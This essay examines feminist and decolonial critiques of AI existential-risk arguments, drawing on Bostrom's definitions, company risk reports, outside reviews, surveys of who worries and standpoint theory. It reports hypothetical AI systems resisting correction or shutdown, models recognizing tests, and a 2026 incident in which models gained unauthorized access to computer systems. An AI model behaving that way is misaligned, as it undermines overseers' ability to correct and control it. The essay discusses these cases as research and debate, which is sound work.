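# Feminist and Decolonial Critiques of Existential-Risk Framings of AI

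## The existential-risk framing of AI and the critics who dispute it

The existential-risk framing of AI, used by many AI researchers, company heads and politicians, presents human extinction or a takeover by machines as the chief reason to study or govern AI. Feminist and decolonial critics argue that this framing expresses the outlook of a small group, mostly Western, male and wealthy, and that it draws attention away from the harms AI already does to people with little power, from biased decisions about medical care to toxic waste from discarded hardware. The dispute overlaps with a division between two research fields. AI safety researchers study misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), misuse, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests. AI ethics researchers study discrimination, surveillance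 and exploitation.

### What counts as an existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable risk, while a fatal crash is personal and "terminal". A recession in one country is local and endurable, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Genocide is classed as local and terminal because it destroys a people while the rest of the species survives. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk, because humanity as a whole could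 recover from it. Bostrom adds that an endurable risk may still be very serious.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) extended his earlier grid of risks to include future generations. An existential risk now had to affect all or almost all later generations and be "crushing", meaning that it would kill people or permanently and drastically lower their quality of life. Extinction is only one of four ways to meet that standard. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for something close to the greatest achievable economic productivity and control over nature. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

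Bostrom defines two terms in ways that matter a great deal to the critics. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*, so descendants who had altered their biology beyond recognition would still count. "Risk", as he uses it, depends on what a reasonable person should believe on the evidence available at the time. The first atomic test therefore posed an existential risk, because some people then worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, though this was later found to be physically impossible. Philosophers are still working on the definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value (value weighted by probability). "Global catastrophe" is a looser term for any disaster that kills or ruins very many people worldwide, whether or not humanity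 survives.

### The argument that AI could cause one

Bostrom's 2002 list of ways for the world to end already included a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Defenders of the framing have refined the argument since then, and their versions differ, but most need something like five premises:

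1. Developers will build AI systems capable enough to overpower human institutions if the systems act against them.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that differ from ours, because no known training method guarantees which goals a system ends up with.
3. Such a system will tend to resist correction, since people who switch it off or retrain it would keep it from reaching its goals.
4. People will fail to notice the problem, or to stop the system, in time.
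5. The resulting loss of control will be irreversible, and it will end in extinction or in the permanent loss of humanity's say over its own future.

The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone; the calculating device in Bostrom's example is doing what its user asked for. But it does require all five premises. Someone who thinks AI progress will stall rejects an early premise, and someone who expects engineers to catch a dangerous system and shut it down rejects a later one.

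AI companies now argue over these premises in detail when assessing their own products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's case on misalignment in its Claude models as a series of numbered claims. Anthropic judges that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, the company considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to be effective against the catastrophic harm that might result. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than its staff believe.

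### How seriously people take the danger

Before 2023 the argument circulated mainly among philosophers, AI safety researchers and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good for a given amount of money or effort. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, declared in a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

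The organizers wanted to make the subject respectable. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble on how difficult people can find it to voice concern about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, refers to bringing the topic "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming eccentric. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety also called it crucial to address the harms that people across the world already feel from AI, but the sentence that everybody signed omits those harms.

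Since then the debate has moved from open letters to technical audits. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low". METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined that rating in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm; they put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"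 and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement therefore depends mainly on the premise about capability, which of the five is the most likely to change from one model to the next.

The review's three writers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their effort as relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic a veto over publication, though the company redacted nothing. A second team had much wider access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI systems that speed up AI research. In November that team again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

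Some of the worry about AI now comes from real incidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that after a wave of such incidents, a number of researchers and industry leaders came to see the danger of losing control of AI as urgent enough to justify slowing its development. Cotra, who shares much of the concern, calls the science of measuring this danger "nascent" and says even that is generous. The people closest to the evidence rate the present danger as low, but many of them expect it to grow, and they have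 limited confidence in their methods of measuring it.

### Two traditions behind the critique

Feminist science studies took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when historians, philosophers and working scientists began to ask how the near absence of women from laboratories had affected what scientists studied and concluded. Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, contributed one of the field's central ideas, situated knowledge, which holds that every knowledge claim comes from a particular place and body, even when people present it as a view from nowhere. Standpoint theory goes further and holds that some social positions, worked through critically, give better access to some truths. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) makes the related point that scientists rely on epistemic values such as consistency and falsifiability, but that moral and social values also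 guide which problems they choose and how they apply the results. The paper's example is an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, which used past medical spending as a proxy for medical need. This choice looked purely technical and was natural in a system intent on containing costs, but it led the algorithm to turn away African-American patients at a higher rate than white patients.

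Decolonial theory starts from the observation that patterns of power, knowledge and labor established under colonial rule have outlasted it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called these patterns coloniality. As Mohamed and his co-authors summarize him, this power works through control of authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and people's sense of themselves. Decolonial scholars therefore distinguish the return of territory, which most colonies achieved in the twentieth century, from a structural decolonization that would also undo inherited assumptions about whose knowledge counts. Applied to AI, the theory highlights the divide between a few centers of technological power, where companies design the systems and write the ethical principles, and the peripheries, which supply labor, data and minerals but have little say. Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked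 at DeepMind, warn that this picture can be reduced to a crude opposition of "the West and the rest", and that scholars who use it may speak for the oppressed instead of listening to them.

Critics who draw on these traditions disagree about the danger itself, and some deny it. *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI*, a 2023 essay in DAME, holds that artificial intelligence does not exist and "won't for a long time, if ever", and describes ChatGPT as powerful autocorrect. The essay was about systems far weaker than the ones METR reviewed three years later. Mohamed and colleagues, by contrast, call the safety of very general AI a "critical" issue. They criticize how it was handled in the Asilomar principles, an early set of guidelines that AI researchers and others adopted in 2017. The principles dealt with that issue and with autonomous weapons, but in Mohamed and colleagues' view, the drafters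 did not recognize that conflict zones in developing countries feel such risks first, or ask whose values the principles represented.

Other critics dispute the priority given to existential risk or redefine the term. Singh and Vale do both in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They argue that what AI is doing to poorer, mostly formerly colonized countries deserves more concern than a future superintelligence. They also propose the term "existentially adverse outcomes", which can build up from a population's vulnerability and exposure without any single catastrophic event. They suggest that Bostrom's own category of "flawed realization" would apply if humanity escaped a hostile superintelligence in a way that caused ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations.

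### Six kinds of claim

Critics often make several charges in one breath, and so do the people who answer them. The charges call for different sorts of evidence.

| Kind of claim | What the critic asserts | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A narrow group of people holds and promotes the view | Surveys, lists of signatories, records of funding |
| Epistemic | That group is badly placed to judge the danger | Forecasting records; whether people in other positions, given the same evidence, judge differently |
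| Conceptual | "Humanity" and "catastrophe" carry partial meanings in the framing | Close reading of definitions, and cases that the definitions sort badly |
| Moral | The framing gives some lives the wrong weight | Moral principles and judgments about cases |
| Historical | The ideas descend from older and discredited ones | Texts, archives, lines of influence |
| Causal | The warnings draw attention, money and law away from present harms | Comparisons of news coverage, budgets and legislation over time |

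Much of the conceptual charge draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that a Western bourgeois figure is treated as the human being in general. The best-known historical charge comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the pursuit of general AI to seven ideologies that they group under the acronym TESCREAL.

A critic who moves from one kind of claim to another needs an extra premise. Even if wealthy men do make up most of those who warn of extinction, this shows that they are mistaken only if their position distorts their judgment on this subject, which the critic has to show separately. A historical charge likewise bears on the truth of the view only through a debunking argument, which calls a belief unjustified because of how people came to hold it. None of the six kinds of claim alone contradicts a premise in the case for AI catastrophe. Whether the danger is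 real is a separate question from whether the warnings are parochial in origin or harmful in effect.

Singh and Vale's closing sentence combines five claims. "Far-off AI apocalypses may capture the imagination", they write, but "distract from the real military, economic and environmental hazards experienced by the South." "Far-off" is a forecast about AI itself. "Capture the imagination" hints at an epistemic claim, which they develop just before, that some risks attract interest because they are easy to picture, sudden and technological, whatever their likelihood. "Real" is a conceptual distinction between hazards that count and those that do not. The reference to the South implies a moral claim about whose injuries should come first. "Distract" is a causal claim about where researchers, funders and legislators would otherwise have looked. What the essay reports about drones, call centers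 and electronic waste, even if accurate, is not evidence for that causal claim.

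## Who argues that AI could end humanity, and who worries about it

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, made an early version of the descriptive charge in the *New York Times* in 2016. She wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence belonged to affluent white men. For them the biggest threat might be a machine predator, while people who already face bias have more immediate threats. Her claim covers both who speaks publicly about the danger and who fears it. These groups could differ, since a small circle can voice a fear that millions of people share. The charge therefore needs checking separately for the people who set the agenda, for AI researchers at large and for the public.

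### The people who set the agenda

There is no full list of people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, so evidence about who they are comes from surveys of the communities around them. One such community is effective altruism, a movement that is an important funder of AI safety. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, the most recent one, 68.8% of respondents were men, 26.3% were women and 75% were white. The median age was 31. Among those who named a university they had attended, almost 80% named one ranked in the world's top 200. The survey had no question about income, so attendance at prestigious universities is its closest measure of wealth. The share of men was down from 75.9% in 2014, and the share of white respondents was down from 83.4% in 2018. All these figures describe only the people who chose to respond, about 2,000 in 2024, and the movement's true make-up is unknown.

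Belonging to the movement also doesn't imply worrying about AI. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% of respondents to the same survey rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health and poverty. When asked to divide the movement's resources, they gave on average 35.0% to longtermist causes and 36.6% to causes that help people in the near term.

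Demographic differences in these ratings were small. Women and non-binary respondents tended to rate climate change, mental health and global poverty somewhat higher than men did. Engagement with the movement was by far the best predictor, and highly engaged respondents rated AI risks higher. Either involvement teaches people to worry about AI, or people who already worry about it get more involved. Ballan also reports that respondents who trusted mainstream experts more gave AI risks lower priority. Critics looking for narrowness in this group might do better to examine its shared assumptions than its gender makeup.

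AI safety researchers are a smaller and more male group. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 people who work on preventing misalignment. The sample was 84% male and mostly under 30, and the employers that respondents named are mostly in North America and Europe. (The text also gives a ratio of nine men to one woman, but 84% is about five to one.) Berg and colleagues recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong, so the sample may over-represent its readers. They report that men and women in the field differ on basic questions, such as whether alignment work requires an engineering background, but the sample included only about 20 women.

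Newer entrants are more mixed in gender. MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that women were 28% of the applicants who met the mentors' standard in the summer 2026 cohort (30 women, 76 men and one non-binary person). Women's share of all applicants rose from 24% to 31% over the last four cohorts. In the latest cohort, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the standard, a gap that chance could easily produce.

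Women are even scarcer on company boards. Fortune (2025) describes an analysis of 140 of the best-funded AI companies headquartered in California, in which women held 15% of the board seats at private companies and more than 40% of the boards had no women. Company directors set the agenda for AI, but most of them have never said anything about extinction, so these figures support a criticism of the industry as a whole more than of the people in it who warn about extinction.

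The other numbers also mean little without a comparison. AI research in general is about as male as AI safety. In the largest recent survey of the field, described below, 81% of the researchers were men. Effective altruism, at 69% male, is closer to balance than AI research. The critics are right that men dominate the groups that warn of extinction, but men also dominate the groups that dismiss the warning, so male dominance cannot explain why they disagree. A critic may reasonably answer that the real complaint is the narrowness of the whole field, but that complaint no longer singles out the existential-risk framing.

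### AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that largest survey. The team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between 2020 and early 2024, and analyzed 4,260 completed responses. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. Most respondents worked in universities, a quarter were in the United States, and 17% were in low- and middle-income countries, chiefly China and India. The team offered the survey only in English, and the response rate was 7.6%, so the results represent the field only roughly.

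The researchers asked one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in as many as three. Only 3.4% of the answers were categorized as existential risk. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

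This is a weaker corrective than it looks, because no worry dominated. Bias, a central subject of AI ethics, accounted for 4.5% of answers and inequality for 3.8%, hardly more than existential risk. The total also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk would give up to 10.4%, about level with malicious use. That would be too generous, since some answers carried more than one code and the sample answer for alignment is about high-stakes decisions and doesn't mention takeover. The share of researchers whose chief worry was losing control of AI, or being destroyed by it, was probably between 3% and 10% in the summer of 2024, two years before the security incidents described above.

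Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, appear to show something different. In 2023 the group asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to estimate the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for a third, which specified that people would be unable to control the AI. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Advocates cite these figures as evidence that experts are alarmed, which critics dispute by citing the 3%.

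Both results can be accurate. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance to human extinction through AI and is nearly certain that criminals will use it for fraud. Asked what worries her most, she may well say fraud, because it is already happening and she can picture doing something about it. If every researcher agreed with her, existential risk would get 0% of the answers to the open question, but the median probability given to extinction would still be 5%. The open question identifies each person's greatest worry but doesn't measure how large their other worries are.

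Asking for probabilities has its own weaknesses. A person who has never thought about extinction must come up with a number on the spot, and the wording suggests that the outcome deserves one. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this approach treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty and disagreement. Like the team that asked for probabilities, O'Donovan and colleagues chose a type of question that suited their interests. Their project was part of Public Voices in AI, a publicly funded British program, according to the landing page for their earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Their 2026 paper ends by recommending that researchers and policymakers work on risks "already of clear concern" instead of speculating about future ones.

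A single poll of the public shows the same pattern. Rethink Priorities, which runs the Effective Altruism Survey, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It estimated that 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war, the most common answer. And 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

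The answers to the open question indicate researchers' priorities. The existential-risk framing puts extinction or takeover first, but very few researchers did so in 2024. This supports the critics' view that the most prominent warnings do not represent the profession. The figure does not show that researchers consider the danger negligible, though people often use it that way.

Citing the standpoint theorist Sandra Harding, O'Donovan and colleagues expected marginalized researchers to set different priorities, and some of their evidence supports this. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%) and more insistent that regulators should consider AI's effects on different groups. The paper does not break down existential worry by gender or region, but it does by belief. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or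 alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Researchers' expectations about AI seem to matter at least as much here as their social position.

### The American public

If Crawford's second suggestion is right, worry about extinction should be most common among people who have little else to fear. The most detailed recent test is a YouGov poll (2026) that asked 1,099 American citizens from March 31 to April 2 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Overall, 18% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned.

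YouGov publishes results by race, gender, income and education, but some of the groups are small, and weighting makes their results less precise. Based on the spread of the weights that YouGov reports, weighting increases the variance by a factor of about 1.65, so the 141 Black respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 85. Among them, 25% are very concerned, with a rough margin of error of 1.96 × √(1.65 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 141), or about 9 percentage points either way. The table applies the same formula to each group.

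| Group (respondents) | Very concerned | Rough 95% interval | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (722) | 14% | 11–17% | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Black (141) | 25% | 16–34% | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| Hispanic (156) | 27% | 18–36% | 47% | 28% | 26% |
| Men (533) | 16% | 12–20% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women (565) | 20% | 16–24% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
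| Family income under $50,000 (410) | 22% | 17–27% | 49% | 32% | 20% |
| Family income $100,000 or more (254) | 15% | 9–21% | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| No college degree (711) | 20% | 16–24% | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| College degree (387) | 14% | 10–18% | 43% | 48% | 10% |

Black respondents were 11 points more likely than white respondents to express strong concern, and Hispanic respondents were 13 points more likely, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Both gaps are probably real, but either could be very small or as large as 20 points. The differences by gender (4 points) and income (7 points) are in the same direction but small enough that they could be due to sampling error.

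The gaps nearly disappear when the "somewhat concerned" are included. White respondents chose that milder answer more often, while Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to choose the strongest answer or to say they were not sure. When unsure respondents are excluded, part of the gap returns, with 51% of white, 58% of Black and 63% of Hispanic respondents at least somewhat concerned, but the groups are so small that these differences could be due to chance.

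Some people prefer the ends of a rating scale, which could produce the same pattern without any difference in fear. Other questions in YouGov's poll suggest this is unlikely to explain the result for Black respondents. 34% of them were very concerned about AI reinforcing society's biases, compared with 37% of white respondents, and the two groups were within a point of each other on the concentration of power in technology companies. A preference for strong answers may explain part of the Hispanic figure, since Hispanic respondents also gave the strongest answer more often on some other subjects, such as job losses.

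Groups differed most clearly in how many people dismissed the danger. Nearly half of college graduates were not very or not at all concerned, compared with 32% of people without a degree. The gap between the highest and lowest income groups was almost as large, and both gaps are well outside the margin of error. In this poll, well-off and educated Americans were the most likely to be unconcerned about human extinction, roughly the reverse of what Crawford suggested.

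The pattern resembles an older finding in the psychology of risk. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of about 1,500 Americans who had rated the danger of hazards such as nuclear waste, pesticides and street drugs. White men consistently gave lower ratings than white women and people of other races did, a result psychologists now call the white male effect. About 30% of the white men pulled down the group's average by rating the risks very low, while the rest did not give especially low ratings. The men in that 30% tended to be better educated, richer, more conservative and more trusting of authorities. Flynn and his colleagues suspected that such men see less danger in technologies because they do more to create and manage them and benefit more from them.

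YouGov does not publish figures for white men as a group, so its poll cannot be used to confirm that the effect extends to AI extinction. Well-off respondents dismiss the risk at high rates, which is consistent with the effect, but the small gap between men and women is less so. If the effect does extend to AI, the white men who warn of extinction are unusual for their group. Their comfortable position would not explain their alarm, since white men who are not alarmed share it.

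American men and women differ more when asked about AI as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative. The gap in optimism was larger, with 22% of men and 11% of women expecting a positive impact. These answers may reflect expectations about jobs, relationships or privacy, so they can't be treated as views on extinction. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found women more doubtful than men that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, yet more willing to support a pause in research, so women's caution doesn't seem to come from expecting AI to be more powerful.

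The political split over AI risk has changed faster than anything else in these surveys. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The liberal figure has since risen to 61%, while the conservative one has barely changed, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals, to whom feminist and decolonial critics might expect to appeal, are now more worried than conservatives.

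Poll results can depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, compared with 45% in YouGov's spring poll. The months between the polls may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains more, since a "potential threat" is a weaker claim than "the end of the human race". "Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a respondent might mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it causes them real anxiety.

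Americans worry far less about extinction than about several other dangers of AI. In YouGov's spring poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (realistic fabricated video and audio), 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, 52% about surveillance states and 37% about the reinforcement of bias. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of humanity. AI researchers ranked their worries in much the same way in 2024, placing existential risk well behind the misuse of existing tools.

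### Outside the United States

Most international polls that critics and defenders cite do not cover extinction. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, titled one such survey *Existential threats*. In August 2024, pollsters questioned 10,659 people for it in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Of these, 60% saw AI as a "significant threat", compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. The specific fears in the survey's summary are job losses and cyberattacks, and 29% of respondents knew little or nothing about AI's risks.

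There is no simple divide between rich and poor countries in how concerned people are about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that, across 25 countries surveyed in 2025, people were most often "more concerned than excited" in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. South Koreans were the least concerned, at 16%. In many of the countries, women were more often concerned than men. Awareness of AI, however, is higher in wealthier countries. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. People's answers about AI's dangers are likely to be unstable where so few know much about it.

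GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* covers only Generation Z, in 33 markets in the summer of 2025. India and the United States had the highest share who called "the dangers of artificial intelligence" very serious, at 40% each, and Indonesia and South Africa were almost as high. The share was 18% in France, 13% in China and 12% in Japan. Young Indians, South Africans and Kenyans were more worried on this question than young people anywhere in Western Europe, but it did not define the dangers.

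A newer poll seems to contradict this. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that people in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. India can come near the top of both lists because a person may expect a technology to do more good than harm and still consider its dangers very serious. The poll also comes closer than most to the subject of extinction, since loss of human control over advanced systems was among the most common fears and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

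Pollsters have asked fewer questions about extinction itself, and the best-documented ones come from the West. In the Western countries where YouGov asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, between 9% and 16% chose robots or AI, while between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a compilation of other organizations' surveys, lists 13 questions on extinction or catastrophe, asked across ten countries, with average agreement of 49%. Because the questions vary so much, this average shows at most that concern is widespread when pollsters raise the subject, not whether people in different countries and occupations fear the same thing.

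Crawford's remark is therefore more accurate about who argues that AI could end humanity than about who worries about it. The communities that made extinction a cause are mostly male, though no more so than AI research in general, and the available figures suggest they are also mostly white and Western. In US polls, worry about extinction is at least as common among women, Black and Hispanic people and the poor as among rich white men. Outside the West, there are clear signs that people fear AI, but few measurements of whether they fear extinction. Defenders of the existential-risk framing can fairly cite the polls against the idea that extinction is a rich man's fantasy. But the polls don't support making extinction the top priority, because hardly any group surveyed ranks it first among its own worries about AI.

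## Does a narrow group of forecasters see the danger less clearly?

The groups that took up preventing human extinction by AI as a cause are mostly male and, on the available figures, mostly white and Western. Critics often infer that people so similar and so comfortable must judge the danger badly. They borrow from feminist philosophy of science, where philosophers have long studied how social position affects what people can know. Most of those philosophers make a more guarded claim than the critics do.

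### What standpoint theorists claim

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, attacked what she called the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. Every means of observation, whether a human eye, a microscope or a spy satellite, shows some things and leaves out others. People who admit this can take responsibility for what they see. Haraway was writing about the science of the Reagan years, but her suspicion also applies to a sentence such as "there is a 10% chance that humanity will lose control of AI", which omits who made the estimate and what they assumed.

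Ordinary scientific method detects only some of the effects of researchers' social position. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, points out that when different teams repeat an experiment, differences in their values tend to show up as differences in their results, but values they all share do not. If every archaeologist at a site assumes that only men hunted, each will assign the spear points to men, and the second team's agreement will look like confirmation of the first team's finding.

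Harding's remedy, explained in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, is "strong objectivity", which starts from the experiences of people whom scientific institutions have excluded and uses them to criticize prevailing standards, including the "weak objectivity" of supposedly value-neutral science. Those experiences provide the questions, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in what powerful people do. Harding takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for bodies and houses, which frees some men for abstract thought, and those men tend to regard this work as nature instead of labor. Someone who starts from women's lives will ask why women do most of it. Anyone can take up such a question. Harding notes that Hegel analyzed the relation of master and slave from the slave's side without having been a slave.

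Decolonial writers make a similar criticism about culture. In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, Mollema (2024) argues that AI systems help impose Western values and ways of knowing on the Global South as if they were universal.

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, distinguishes a social location, which people occupy whether or not they think about it, from a standpoint, which they achieve by working out critically how power affects what they and others know. Standpoint theory is often misread as claiming that oppressed people are automatically right. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist has ever held this, and reports that all sides now agree that a viable theory must not imply it. A social location gives people some knowledge and limits their access to other knowledge. A worker in a Mexican export factory knows in detail how managers get more work out of employees, but may not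 have the information to explain why investors put the factory there or might move it to Indonesia. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, addresses another common misreading by arguing that members of dominant groups can achieve marginalized standpoints too, so a man cannot excuse his ignorance by pointing to his sex.

Haraway and Harding both reject the opposite misreading, that all views are equally good. Haraway calls relativism a second god trick, "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Harding rejects it because feminist and sexist claims usually contradict each other, like the claims that the earth is round and that it is flat. Wylie replaces an absolute standard with a practical test of whether knowledge fits the evidence, coheres with other things people know, and explains a lot. On her account, a standpoint deserves extra trust on a given question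 if the people who hold it do better by those measures. Researchers have to find out case by case which features of a person's position matter for which question.

### Two cases where position helped

Wylie's own example comes from archaeology, where questions about women and gender were raised largely by women from the field's first cohorts to be more than 20% female. They went on to challenge sexist assumptions in nearly every active area of research. Nearly half of the attendees at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism, so a worked-out political standpoint can't explain most of this work. Wylie argues that the presence of women in a strongly masculine discipline unsettled its conventional ideas about gender roles, which made some archaeologists notice what their predecessors had taken for granted.

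Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at MIT, found that face-tracking software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru published a test of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from photographs. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. High overall accuracy had hidden this gap because the usual test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces. The researchers' social position helped them see that there was something to measure, and their test then confirmed it in a way that a skeptic of any background could check. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested this way, so it is harder to tell whether the forecasters are missing something.

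### The objection from inside the field

Cremer and Kemp, who have both worked on existential risk, make the most developed version of the charge. *Democratising Risk* (2021) calls the study of global catastrophes "vital" but argues that existing approaches to existential risk are "not yet fit for purpose" and may even increase harm. The book version (2024) describes a field based mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, supported disproportionately by millionaires and billionaires, and dominated at its highest levels by analytic moral philosophers. Much of their criticism concerns the values built into the field's definitions, but part of it is about knowledge.

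To treat a hazard as a direct existential risk, researchers need a story about how it could kill everyone or ruin humanity's future. The large amount of data on climate change limits the stories they can tell about it. Because they have much less data on AI, a seemingly more complete story is easier to tell and harder to rule out. Cremer and Kemp think this helps to explain why the field often ranks AI above climate change. They argue that such a speculative ranking will to some degree "be an expression of researchers' personal preferences, biases, and imagination". Putting numbers on it can then give it false authority. They single out the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which the press reported widely and often mistook for a probability of extinction.

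Cremer and Kemp's most telling example is the assumption that halting a dangerous technology is infeasible or undesirable. They write that the field's best-known texts make this assumption, and so recommend research into safe general AI where they might have recommended a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp reply that governments have stopped technologies before. American forces tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. Harding describes this kind of error, in which nearly everyone in a group accepts a premise and nobody tests it. But support for a slowdown has since grown in the field, and Cotra links that growth to the security incidents of 2026, not to any broadening of the field's membership.

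### Testing the argument step by step

Put in order, the argument against catastrophe forecasts runs as follows:

1. Forecasts of AI catastrophe rest more on judgment than on data.
2. People's judgment reflects their social position.
3. The forecasters share a social position.
4. Their estimates therefore contain a common error, which they cannot correct by consulting one another.

The first premise is largely right. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so nobody can measure how often one happens. Beard (2020) reviewed the methods for quantifying existential risk, found no single best one, and reported that people in the field often cite poorly executed estimates when better ones exist. Evaluators have since gathered evidence about how AI systems behave, but they still need judgment to get from a security incident to a probability of human extinction. Anyone who puts that probability near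 zero also relies on judgment. The claim in a 2023 DAME essay that artificial intelligence "won't" exist for a long time was also a forecast based on little data.

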